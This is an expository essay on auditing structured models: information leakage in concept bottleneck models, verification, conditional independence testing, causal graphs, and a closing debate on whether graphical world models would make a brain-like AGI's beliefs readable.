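A variable can hide information even if it is trained to match labels. Researchers have measured this in concept bottleneck models, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines as two networks in sequence. The first network predicts labelled concepts from the input, such as "bone spurs" from an X-ray. The second uses the concept scores to predict the answer, such as the severity of arthritis. The graph is a chain, input → scores → answer, so the input can affect the answer only through the scores.

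This guarantee is exact, but it applies to the scores, not the concepts. Suppose one concept in the loading bay example is "person", and the first network outputs 0.9 for a person by day, 0.8 for a person at night and 0.1 for a cat. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies all three correctly. But an alarm that sounds only for scores above 0.85 detects people by day and misses them all at night. The score also carries information about the lighting, although it is labelled only "person".

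This is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it can occur even if the concept network never sees the final task. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer to both was always "no", so the true labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network told them apart with 69% accuracy from the first network's two concept scores. The "is 4" score, for example, depends on how far an image is from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it preserves some of the differences among other digits.

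In three more experiments, Mahinpei and colleagues compared yes-or-no labels with continuous scores:

| Task | Accuracy from labels | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Are most of three numbers positive? (two concepts labelled) | 75% | over 90% |
| Synthetic two-class task, three concepts | 74.5% | 95.9% |
| Odd or even digit, 100 random concepts | 78% | 92% |

In the first task, the two labels determine the answer half of the time and leave a 50/50 guess otherwise, which gives 75% accuracy. The model did better because training both networks jointly encoded information about the missing third number in the other two scores. Adding a free node did not solve the problem, because the node did not consistently learn the missing concept.

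In the second task, changing the concept network's output from linear to sigmoid lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%. The usefulness of the scores therefore depends as much on engineering choices as on the concepts.

The random concepts in the last task had no meaning. Each recorded which side of a random plane an image fell on. One such yes-or-no label gave 56% accuracy and a hundred gave 78%, so rounding every score to 0 or 1 does not prevent leakage if there are many concepts.

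Tests of which parts of an image the concept networks use are less conclusive. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, to pictures of birds. For "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. Saliency maps are approximate, but these results give no reason to assume that a correct score comes from the right part of the image.

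### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a score reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. For a concept c, its score $\hat c$ and an answer y, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. Suppose the answer in the loading bay is "yes" only for a person by day, and all four combinations of object and lighting are equally likely. Knowing whether the object is a person removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. The score of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1 removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62, although the concept's accuracy is perfect.

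Parisini and colleagues also replaced the scores with the true concept values and measured how far accuracy fell below that of a final network trained on true values from the start. They compared two models of images of colored shapes, which differed only in how much weight training gave to the concept labels. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the task. With the true concept values, one model showed no drop and the other a drop of 67 percentage points. An auditor could not have distinguished the two models by the usual accuracy figures. A drop like this is strong evidence of leakage in a standard concept bottleneck model, but a model can leak without such a drop.

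Leakage was more common when concept training was weak and when scores could hold more detail than the labels. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that the task needed. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is a useful measure but far from exact.

Mutual information is hard to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a related measure and find, mainly on synthetic data, that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. A leakage score can also be low because the model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.002 for an energy-based design, which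 predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run. Before trusting a leakage score, an auditor should therefore check in the code which variables feed each prediction.

### Can training remove the leak?

The simplest way to stop concept scores from leaking information is to threshold them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on synthetic data with uninformative concepts, rounding the scores brought accuracy back to about 50%, which is chance level. Averaging repeated predictions before rounding let information through again.

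Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty to the training objective instead. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so any other variation in the score costs something. They then tested how much the scores revealed about factors outside the concept list, as a share of the original uncertainty about those factors:

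| Data | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm and objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (colored shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the first two data sets, the concepts were poor predictors of the answer, so most of the standard model's accuracy had come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably argue that losing this accuracy is not a defect. But on photographs, the penalty removed very little leakage. Even a low leakage figure should be read with care, because with a weaker penalty on the colored shapes, task accuracy was still 100% when measured leakage was only 2.5%. Either a small leak was enough for the whole task, or the measurement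 missed some of the leakage.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the decision into a tree in which each step uses only its own concepts. For an image representation with d dimensions, a number of random concepts proportional to d can preserve the classes, and a tree with m decision points needs m times as many. The proof covers only random concepts, but training can search for concepts that leak class information more efficiently.

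*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. In a test on bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. Some leaky models stopped responding to human corrections of their concepts, but this one still responded, because its training also penalized errors made after such corrections.

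Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same as in the model without leakage, about as many as two copies of that model shared with each other. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its concepts sensibly. But it does not bound the combined effect of the 500 other numbers, so an auditor still could not rule out that a photograph's background affects the answer.

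These positions partly concern different uses. Someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct a concept may prefer the leaky model, but someone who has to show that lighting cannot affect an alarm needs to know everything that reaches the alarm. If developers want to keep the extra information, they can at least give it a separate node, so that the auditor can see its arrow to the answer.

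### Testing one conditional at a time

The graph makes each network easier to test because it limits the number of inputs. An auditor who tries 100 values per input can test every combination for a conditional with two inputs in 10,000 evaluations, which takes a hundredth of a second at a million evaluations per second. With twenty inputs, the same test would need $10^{40}$ evaluations and take about $3\times10^{26}$ years.

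A sweep can miss behavior between grid points, just as it could miss the single delivery code above. The gaps matter less if the auditor knows how steep the function can be. With two inputs that each run from 0 to 1, every point is within about 0.007 of the nearest grid point. If the output changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it differs from the nearest tested value by at most 0.036.

Formal verification covers all possible inputs at once. Suppose a small network has inputs a and b between 0 and 1, one hidden unit $h=\max(0,\,2a-b)$, and outputs $h-3$ as the log-odds of an alarm. Then $2a-b$ lies between −1 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2, and the log-odds are at most −1. The alarm probability is therefore at most 0.27 for every input.

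This method, called interval arithmetic, gives looser bounds in larger networks. If the output subtracts one hidden unit from an identical one, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated and gives a wide range. Exact solvers avoid this by considering whether each unit is on or off, since the network is linear once that is fixed. With 32 units there are up to 4.3 billion combinations, although a solver can often rule out most of them early. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used an exact solver to prove properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units.

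The graph also helps the auditor state what to prove. If object type is an input, "the alarm probability is below 0.01 for every cat" is a precise condition. It is not precise for a network that takes pixels, because nobody can specify the set of all cat images. But a proof about the input "cat" applies to actual cats in the building only if that variable is accurate and free of leakage.

When the networks are separate, an auditor can also test the alarm network by replacing it with a handwritten rule that receives the same scores. If the rule is correct for true object types but the system performs much worse, the alarm network was probably using other information in the scores or correcting their errors.

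### What simpler conditionals cost

Another option is to use conditionals that a person can read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two ways a model can be readable. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Well-named variables help make a graphical model decomposable, at least down to the level of its nodes, but a leaking score violates the requirement that each input have an intuitive explanation.

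In single-cell biology, the scVI model represents the activity of thousands of genes with a few latent variables and a neural decoder. In 2020, Svensson and colleagues introduced LDVAE, which keeps the neural inference network but makes the decoder linear. Each decoder weight shows how strongly one latent variable raises or lowers one gene's activity, and they reported only a small loss of accuracy. With ten latent variables and 2,000 genes, there are 20,000 such weights, so the decoder is decomposable but not simulatable. Rotating the latent variables would also change the weights without changing the fit, so the set of genes linked to each variable is not unique.

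Lipton is skeptical of linear models for similar reasons. He argues that a large linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that the weight on one input can depend on which others the model includes. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes old age.

Moran and colleagues keep a neural decoder but let each observed feature depend on only a few latent variables. In their experiments, this sparse decoder had lower error on held-out data than related methods, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. Sparsity also makes it practical to sweep a feature's inputs over a grid. With 100 values per latent variable, a gene that depends on two of ten latent variables needs 10,000 evaluations instead of $10^{20}$.

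Additive networks give each input its own small network and sum the results, so twenty inputs need only 2,000 evaluations. Like a single sigmoid unit, they cannot express the "exactly one of two" rule and get at most three of its four cases right. They may lose little accuracy on data without strong interactions. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2020 that additive networks were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees.

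In a monotone network, raising an input can never lower the output. Evaluating the network at the lowest and highest corners of any box of inputs therefore gives the exact range of its output over that box. But monotonicity also limits what the network can represent. For example, an alarm that is monotone in object size could not respond to a person while ignoring both a smaller cat and a larger truck.

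A final network that poorly matches its task can lose much of its accuracy and affect other parts of the model. Parisini and colleagues trained linear final networks on true concept labels for three synthetic data sets. Accuracy was 1.000 on all three when the task was linear, but 0.687, 0.807 and 0.859 after they added nonlinear terms. When they trained complete models with a linear final network, the nonlinear tasks produced more leakage in seven of nine comparisons. The concept scores had taken over some of the calculation that the final network could not do, which an auditor who reads only that network would miss.

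Fitting a formula to a conditional after training avoids this, because the original network stays in place. Cranmer and colleagues did this in 2020 with networks trained on physical simulations, including one of dark matter, where the formula worked better than the network on data unlike the training set. For an audit, though, the formula only approximates the network, and small differences can compound when a model applies the same conditional repeatedly. If a formula for a state-space model overestimates a quantity's growth factor by 1% at each step, its prediction is about 2.7 times too large after 100 steps.

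## Does the graph describe the world or only the model?

A model satisfies the independences in its graph whatever the data look like, but the real loading bay may not. An auditor who wants to make a claim about the building has to check whether the independences hold there too, and whether the arrows run from causes to effects.

### Where a forbidden dependence goes

Suppose again that people make up 80% of objects by day and 20% by night, while the graph makes object type and lighting independent. If the training data record both variables, training fits each conditional separately and loses the dependence, so the model generates a person by day in 25% of frames instead of 40%. This lowers the model's log-probability by 0.28 bits per frame, the mutual information between the two variables, and larger networks cannot recover it.

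A missing arrow into the alarm has a similar effect. If the real alarm responds to 90% of people by day and 50% by night, a model without an arrow from lighting to the alarm learns the weighted average, 82%. If more people start coming at night, that average will be wrong.

When the variables are latent, training can keep the dependence by moving it into the decoder. Let size $c_1$ and lighting $c_2$ be standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.6, and let the model require independent latent variables. It can use

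$$z_1=c_1,\qquad z_2=\frac{c_2-0.6\,c_1}{0.8}$$

which are independent, with a decoder that first computes the lighting as $0.6z_1+0.8z_2$. This model obeys its graph and generates exactly the right distribution of images. But if an auditor raises the variable labelled "size" by one unit, the scene also gets brighter by 0.6.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. If the real factors are correlated and the prior makes the latent variables independent, the model can match the data only by mixing the factors. In the rotation example in the section on names, the true variables fit the data as well as false ones did, but here they fit worse. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models and found that existing methods for separating factors could not overcome this. One group of 180 models learned from images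 in which object size was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the model with the best separation score had two latent variables that each mixed size and angle. A small number of labels after training was enough to separate the factors.

The overall training score may not reveal a missing arrow either. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, altered images of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes were also brighter, then fitted three graphs. Higher scores are better, and the first two columns are lower bounds:

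| Arrows in the graph | Whole model | Image, given its parents | Brightness, given its parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5925.26 | −5919.14 | −5.19 |
| Thickness and brightness → image | −5526.50 | −5520.37 | −5.19 |
| The same, plus thickness → brightness (the true graph) | −5692.94 | −5687.71 | −4.30 |

The second graph is wrong but has the best total. Its missing arrow worsens the score in the last column by 0.89, which is tiny compared with the image scores. The image networks in the last two rows have the same inputs, so the gap of 167 between their scores probably comes from training rather than the graph. An auditor comparing two graphs should therefore look at each conditional's score separately.

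### Testing a missing arrow

An auditor can test an independence directly if the log records the relevant variables. The camera's graph implies that lighting and the alarm are independent given the object type. With two types, person and cat, the auditor can split the log by type and test for dependence within each part. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that this approach works for any discrete conditioning variable, in the sense that some test keeps its false-positive rate below a chosen limit at every sample size and detects any dependence given enough data.

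Now suppose that the alarm should depend on a continuous measurement, the object's size. No two objects have exactly the same size, so the auditor has no groups to compare. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this problem has no general solution. Let $\mathcal P_0$ contain every distribution with a density in which X and Y are independent given Z, and let $\mathcal Q_0$ contain every other distribution with a density. For any test and any sample size,

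$$\Pr_P(\text{reject})\le\alpha\ \text{ for all }P\in\mathcal P_0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr_Q(\text{reject})\le\alpha\ \text{ for all }Q\in\mathcal Q_0$$

A test whose false alarm rate never exceeds 5% therefore detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

In their proof, Shah and Peters start from any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. They shorten X to a finite number of binary digits and insert those digits into Z, far enough along that Z barely changes. Anyone who knows the new Z exactly can reconstruct the shortened X, so X adds no information about Y. The original and altered distributions produce samples so similar that a test has to treat them almost alike.

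*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete case. A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus separate noise of variance 1. They have a correlation of 0.89 and are independent given C. But nobody would discover the independence without knowing which digit to examine, and an ordinary computer file would not store that digit.

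Most practical tests offer a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters require. For each distribution in which the independence holds, the rate of false alarms falls to the chosen level as data accumulate, but no single sample size is enough for all such distributions. Two earlier papers claimed that tests of this kind could also detect every dependence, given enough data. Sutherland explains that both proofs had errors and shows that no such test exists, even if the dependent distributions must have smooth densities. For any test with this weaker guarantee, there is some dependence that it detects, in the limit, at a rate barely above the rate of false alarms.

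The weaker promise does allow useful tests, however. Sutherland constructs one from a measure of dependence Δ and a threshold δ that the user chooses. With unlimited data, its probability of rejecting approaches

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\min(1,\Delta/\delta)$$

so with a 5% level it always detects a dependence at the threshold and detects one half as strong 52.5% of the time. These are limits, and they do not tell an auditor how much data is enough.

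### Assumptions that rescue a test

To get a useful test for a continuous Z, the auditor has to exclude cases like the thirtieth digit. Several kinds of assumption do this:

- **Smoothness.** If the distribution of X and Y changes slowly with Z, the auditor can sort the objects into narrow size ranges and treat each range as a group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) develops this approach.
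- **Shape.** *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) shows that a restriction such as monotonicity can replace smoothness. An auditor might know, for example, that one variable tends to rise with another.
- **A known conditional.** If the auditor knows the distribution of X given Z, new values of X drawn from it show what the data would look like without a dependence. An auditor who controls the lamps with a random schedule has this knowledge by design.
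- **Accurate regression.** Shah and Peters predict X from Z and Y from Z, multiply the two prediction errors for each case, and test whether the products average zero.

The regression test is valid if the product of the two fitted regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages, shrinks faster than one over the sample size. With 10,000 cases, this means errors well below 0.01 each. The test detects only dependences that leave a nonzero average covariance. If bright light makes the alarm more likely for small objects and less likely for large ones, the two effects can cancel.

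He and colleagues studied a popular family of tests to which this one nearly belongs, and traced their false positives to errors in the regressions. If the regression misses part of the effect of size, that part remains in both prediction errors and looks like a dependence between lighting and the alarm. With perfect regressions, a valid and powerful test is easy to construct. They also found that tuning the test to detect subtler dependences can cause more false positives.

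A rejected independence is weaker evidence against a graph than it appears. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) notes that graphs drawn by experts can violate a surprisingly high share of the independences they imply on real data, partly because of hidden common causes and partly because the tests raise false alarms. It uses copies of the graph with shuffled node labels as a baseline, since a good graph should have fewer violations than these copies. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) instead checks whether extreme values spread through the system along the graph's arrows.

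### Independences that involve latent variables

None of these tests applies directly to an independence given a latent variable, and using inferred values in its place can make a correct graph look wrong. Suppose half of all objects are people, and an alarm, a guard and an inference network each detect whether an object is a person with 90% accuracy and independent errors. The alarm and the guard's report are independent given the true object. But the inferred object only partly blocks the path between them, so when the network infers a person, the alarm sounds 89% of the time if the guard also reports a person and 50% of the time otherwise.

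Some latent structures leave nothing to test, such as a single latent variable that can hold a copy of the whole observation.

An auditor can still test what the model generates. A predictive check simulates many data sets from the model, computes a chosen statistic for each, and measures how often it is at least as large as in the real data. For the camera, a useful statistic is the share of frames that show a person by day. In samples of 1,000 frames simulated from the model, this share averages 25%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so a real share of 40% would be clear evidence against the model. The real data should not have been used in training. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) explains that a check that reuses the training data has miscalibrated p-values, and that held-out data solves this problem under standard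 conditions.

The result also depends on where the simulated latent values come from. Dutta and Moran generated 500 data sets from two latent clusters and fitted a model that assumed a single Gaussian. Samples from the model's prior failed to match the held-out data, but samples from the aggregated posterior matched it, at least on the overall average, the statistic they tested. Their check uses the aggregated posterior, which suits the many image generators that sample the same way. To check a graph over the latent variables, an auditor should sample from the prior instead, because the aggregated posterior can restore dependences that the prior excludes.

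*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) comes closer to testing whether variables are independent given a latent variable. In a model of documents, it infers each document's topics from half of the words and checks the predictions against the other half. In the model, only the topics connect the two halves, so a poor prediction may mean that something else connects them.

No predictive check would detect a fault in the model of size and lighting above, because its images have exactly the right distribution.

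### Two graphs for the same data

"Lighting does not affect the alarm" is usually a causal claim, not just a statement of independence. It means that turning on a lamp would not change how often the alarm sounds. Two graphs can fit the data equally well and still make different predictions about what turning on the lamp would do.

Let X be a fair coin, and let Y agree with X with probability 0.8. Either variable could be the parent:

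$$p(X)\,p(Y\mid X)=p(Y)\,p(X\mid Y)$$

Both products give each matching pair a probability of 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1. To predict what happens when someone sets Y to 1, we replace the conditional of Y with the constant 1 and leave the rest of the model alone. If the arrow runs from X to Y, this has no effect on X. If it runs from Y to X, the new value passes along it:

| Probability that X is 1 | X → Y | Y → X |
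|---|---|---|
| With no information about Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After observing that Y is 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After setting Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives Pearl's rule that reversing arrows preserves equivalence as long as it neither creates nor destroys a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. A fully connected graph has no such collider, so every ordering of the variables gives an equivalent graph (24 graphs for four variables), and the data cannot rule out any of them.

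The camera's original graph has one such collider, at the image, which fixes the arrows from object type and lighting. The arrow from object type to alarm can be reversed, so the data cannot show whether cats fail to trigger the alarm or the alarm scares cats away. Turning on a lamp leaves the alarm rate unchanged in both graphs, so the auditor's main claim does not depend on the direction of that arrow.

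This is no longer true if people come mostly when the bay is lit. Object type and lighting then need an arrow between them, and the collider no longer fixes the direction of any arrow. People may avoid the dark, or the lamps may have a motion sensor that responds mainly to people. With the earlier numbers, both explanations give an alarm rate of 0.74 with the lights on and 0.26 with them off. Keeping the lights on permanently would make the rate 0.74 if people avoid the dark, but 0.50 if the lamps respond to people.

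### What expressive networks cannot settle

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that a neural network will not find the right causal model by itself, however large it is. The paper uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents and random noise, and two variables with a hidden common cause share a noise source. In a neural causal model, the functions are neural networks and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1.

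For variables with finitely many values, Xia and colleagues show that every structural causal model has a neural causal model that matches it completely, including the effects of every intervention. But for almost every true model, other neural models also match the data perfectly and predict different effects, so greater capacity does not help identify the right one.

The graph supplies the missing information. If it is correct and there are no hidden common causes, any neural model that has this graph and matches the data predicts the effect of every intervention correctly. The user computes each prediction by replacing one network with a constant and running the model, as in the coin example.

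When variables have hidden common causes, the graph and the data determine some causal effects but not others. Xia and colleagues give a procedure for telling which. It trains two models with the same graph to fit the data, making the effect as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other. If the two models agree on the effect, the graph and the data determine it.

In the coin example, suppose X affects Y and a hidden cause may affect both, and we want the probability that Y is 1 if we set X to 1. In half of all cases X is already 1, and Y is 1 in 80% of those. The data don't show what Y would be in the other half if X were set to 1, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and the two models should disagree by ending up at opposite ends of that range. Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on four graphs that determine the effect and four that do not, and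 report that the simulations support it. In practice, training is imperfect, so the user has to choose how small a gap counts as agreement.

### Counterfactuals for single images

Pawlowski and colleagues' deep structural causal models apply the same idea to images and to questions about individual cases, such as how a particular brain scan would look if the patient were older. The model answers in three steps. It infers the noise that produced the observed image, changes the chosen variable, and runs the networks again with the same noise. If the decoder has a constant variance, the new image is

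$$\tilde x=x+\mu(z;\text{new parents})-\mu(z;\text{old parents})$$

where μ is the decoder's mean and z the inferred noise. The original image stays in the formula, which preserves fine details such as the folds of a brain.

For the digits, Pawlowski and colleagues could compute the true answer to "what if the stroke were thicker by 2?" The average pixel error was 41.6 without any arrows, 31.8 with arrows only into the image, and 17.6 with the true graph. The model with arrows only into the image had the best total score earlier, but its error here was almost twice that of the model with the true graph. It made the strokes thicker but not brighter, because its graph has no arrow from thickness to brightness. For the brain scans, nobody knows the true answers, and Pawlowski and colleagues warn that any conclusion depends on the assumed model being correct. The method also assumes that there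 are no hidden common causes.

Even a correct graph does not determine every counterfactual. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that the graph restricts the possible answers and that further assumptions about the functions are needed to settle on one. The coin example shows why. Suppose X causes Y, both came up 1, and we want to know what Y would have been if X had been 0. If the noise determines whether Y copies X or reverses it, Y would certainly have been 0. If the noise instead determines Y separately for each value of X, Y would still have been 1 with probability 0.2. Both mechanisms have the same graph, produce the same data and give the same results in every experiment.

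### What happens when the graph is wrong

Recent experiments confirm that a causal model can perform worse than a simpler method when its arrows are wrong. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) uses generated medical images to enlarge training sets. When the researchers kept the same data but reversed all the arrows in the model, the causal method did only as well as the worse of two methods that ignore arrow direction. The researchers acknowledge that reversing every arrow is an extreme case.

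*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) uses deep causal models to find which parts of a system changed when it began to behave abnormally. Missing arrows in the graph can remove the true explanation from the list of candidates, while extra arrows can only add false ones. An auditor who is unsure about an arrow should therefore usually include it and accept a less precise answer.

*Use What You Know* (2026) trains a network to estimate causal effects from data and a partly specified graph. In a two-variable case where the data contained no evidence of direction, a network given the wrong arrow correctly calculated the effect that arrow implied, so its estimate was wrong. The paper recommends leaving an arrow unspecified when its direction is uncertain.

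A small experiment can often settle the causal direction. In 50 trials with Y set to 1, X should be 1 about 25 times if X causes Y and about 40 times if Y causes X, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large. In the loading bay, someone could override the motion sensor, switch the lamps at random for a few weeks, and compare the alarm rates with the lamps on and off.

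## Would this structure keep the world model of a brain-like AGI readable?

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that people could read the world model of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn to do most of what people do. Such a system would need a model of nearly everything. If that model were a probabilistic graph with named variables, people might be able to inspect what the system believes and what it is trying to bring about.

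### What a brain-like AGI would learn

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety and brain algorithms, describes a brain-like AGI in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He says that most of the human brain, including the cortex, starts life knowing almost nothing and learns from experience, while a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives. An AGI built this way would learn a large generative model of the world. A planner would use the model to imagine the results of possible actions, and a value function would score them.

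Byrnes thinks people would write and understand most of the machinery: the learning algorithm, the algorithm that answers queries, and the format of the stored knowledge. They just couldn't read the knowledge itself. Language models already fit this description, since engineers know exactly how training changes the weights but not what the weights mean. A learned Bayes net (directed graphical model) would also fit. This matters for safety because the main danger Byrnes sees is that the value function marks something in the world model as desirable when it shouldn't. To find the mistake, someone would have to read the marked entry.

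Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks where a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be in a more readable AGI. If people wrote all such facts into the source code, it would be too long for anyone to follow, because even this one has many details: there are many types of tire, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If the system learned the fact instead, its learning algorithm might be simple and legible, but that would not by itself make what it learned readable, since GPT-3's learning algorithm was also simple and legible.

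Readers suggested two ways to deal with this problem. First, the learning algorithm might store its concepts in a known format, so that people could understand what each entry does even if there were a billion entries. A graphical model offers roughly this. Second, people could accept an unreadable world model as long as the AGI's values are readable, but a value that refers to an entry in the world model is only as readable as that entry.

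### Do the names do all the work?

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes that graphs are readable at all. His example is a standard one from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, both of these affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness makes it slippery. The graph looks easy to interpret because its variables have familiar names, but the names are not part of the mathematics. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. Replacing every name with a random string leaves the model's content unchanged but makes it look much less readable.

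Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internals to things in the world. He argues that checking whether a node named "tree" robustly tracks trees is the same problem as checking whether a neuron does, and that we are no better at solving it for graphical models. Deep learning might even be safer in this respect, because unlabelled neurons have no names that could make people think they understand them.

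He is right that the names need separate evidence. The results on identifiability support this, since even the strongest of them don't establish which coordinate represents the lighting. But in his example, the first variable is independent of the fourth given the two middle ones, and replacing the names with random strings doesn't change that. An auditor could still prove this independence, but only as a statement about node 1 and node 4 that would hold whatever they represented.

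One reply to Wentworth was that a variable's name in an engineered system is often justified by where its value comes from. A program may look up the season in a calendar and read the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. This reply works well for observed variables, but no sensor measures a latent variable. Wentworth also answered that a system that matches deep learning has to generate much of its own structure, because people can't write all of it by hand. He extended his argument to ordinary software, where many familiar bugs occur because variables no longer match what they are supposed to represent.

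### Fewer parameters, up to a point

Byrnes agreed with the main point of Wentworth's post but found its title too strong. A probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needs 5,000 for the same task. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can read either model. Byrnes suggested a title saying that probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". He thinks today's probabilistic programs are readable because they typically have a handful of meaningful parameters, and that scaling them to an AGI would mean billions of unlabelled nodes and connections learned from data.

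Another commenter doubted that M would be much smaller. They argued that flexible probabilistic programs need about as many parameters as neural networks, except where scientists already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

One participant imagined perfectly converting a large neural network into a somewhat smaller Bayes net, fully labelled and with every node tied to real observations. Using made-up numbers, the participant guessed that if we need 1,000 units of progress before we can trust large models with critical decisions, this conversion would contribute between one and five. Most people in the exchange thought the graph helped, but they disagreed about whether it helped enough to matter.

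### Structure without names

The most optimistic replies came from xuan, then an MIT PhD student working on probabilistic programming, who distinguished two kinds of interpretability. A model is structurally interpretable if a person can follow how its parts fit together, even if the parts have uninformative names. The second kind requires meaningful names, and xuan expected language models to help supply them, since researchers were already using such models to restore meaningful names in deliberately obscured code.

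Two examples illustrate structural interpretability. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's 2015 model represents a handwritten character as a small program that draws it stroke by stroke. Saad and colleagues' 2019 method learns programs that describe time series by combining simple components. A person can read from such a program whether the series probably has a repeating pattern, a trend or a sudden change. Both groups designed the space of possible programs so that every program in it would have a meaning.

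Byrnes accepted these examples but doubted that the approach would scale. A model of the whole world has to cover the color of tires, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when to try a particular inequality in a math problem. It might be a billion times as complicated as a model of handwriting, and he saw no reason to expect its structure to stay readable.

In response, xuan pointed to large models that are both useful and readable, though no single person understands all of them: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which computes how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These examples refute the idea that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. But people wrote these models, and xuan conceded that program synthesis, in which a computer writes the program, was still in its infancy. The models also consist more of general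 rules than of particular facts. RenderMan contains a theory of light, but artists supply the scene. An AGI would also have to learn the scene, including objects such as tires.

### Knowing which algorithm runs

Another argument for graphical models applies even when the nodes are unreadable. One commenter said it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known Bayesian inference algorithm on a huge Bayes net, even if the net itself remained a mystery. The commenter added that anyone who builds the Bayes net directly has this knowledge from the start. More structure also leaves less room for dangerous computations. Wentworth partly agreed, but replied that a Bayes net and a neural network, compared directly, are both circuits that restrict which parts can interact, so the advantage comes from knowing the inference algorithm.

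With discrete tables, or with the Kalman smoother in a structured variational autoencoder, a person can explain how the system gets from observations to beliefs. Neural conditionals can take that advantage away, because most models that have them use a trained inference network instead. The auditor then knows what the network was trained to approximate, but may not know what it computes.

### The case for matrices

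In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) disputes that neural networks are uniquely hard to understand. 1a3orn argues that synchronized matrix operations are by far the easiest to study of all the known ways to build general intelligence. In hardware modelled more closely on neurons, reading the strength of a connection could be a huge undertaking, whereas any weight in a matrix can be read immediately. 1a3orn also argues, less confidently, that the difficulty comes mostly from the domain, since a model of all human writing will be complicated in any format.

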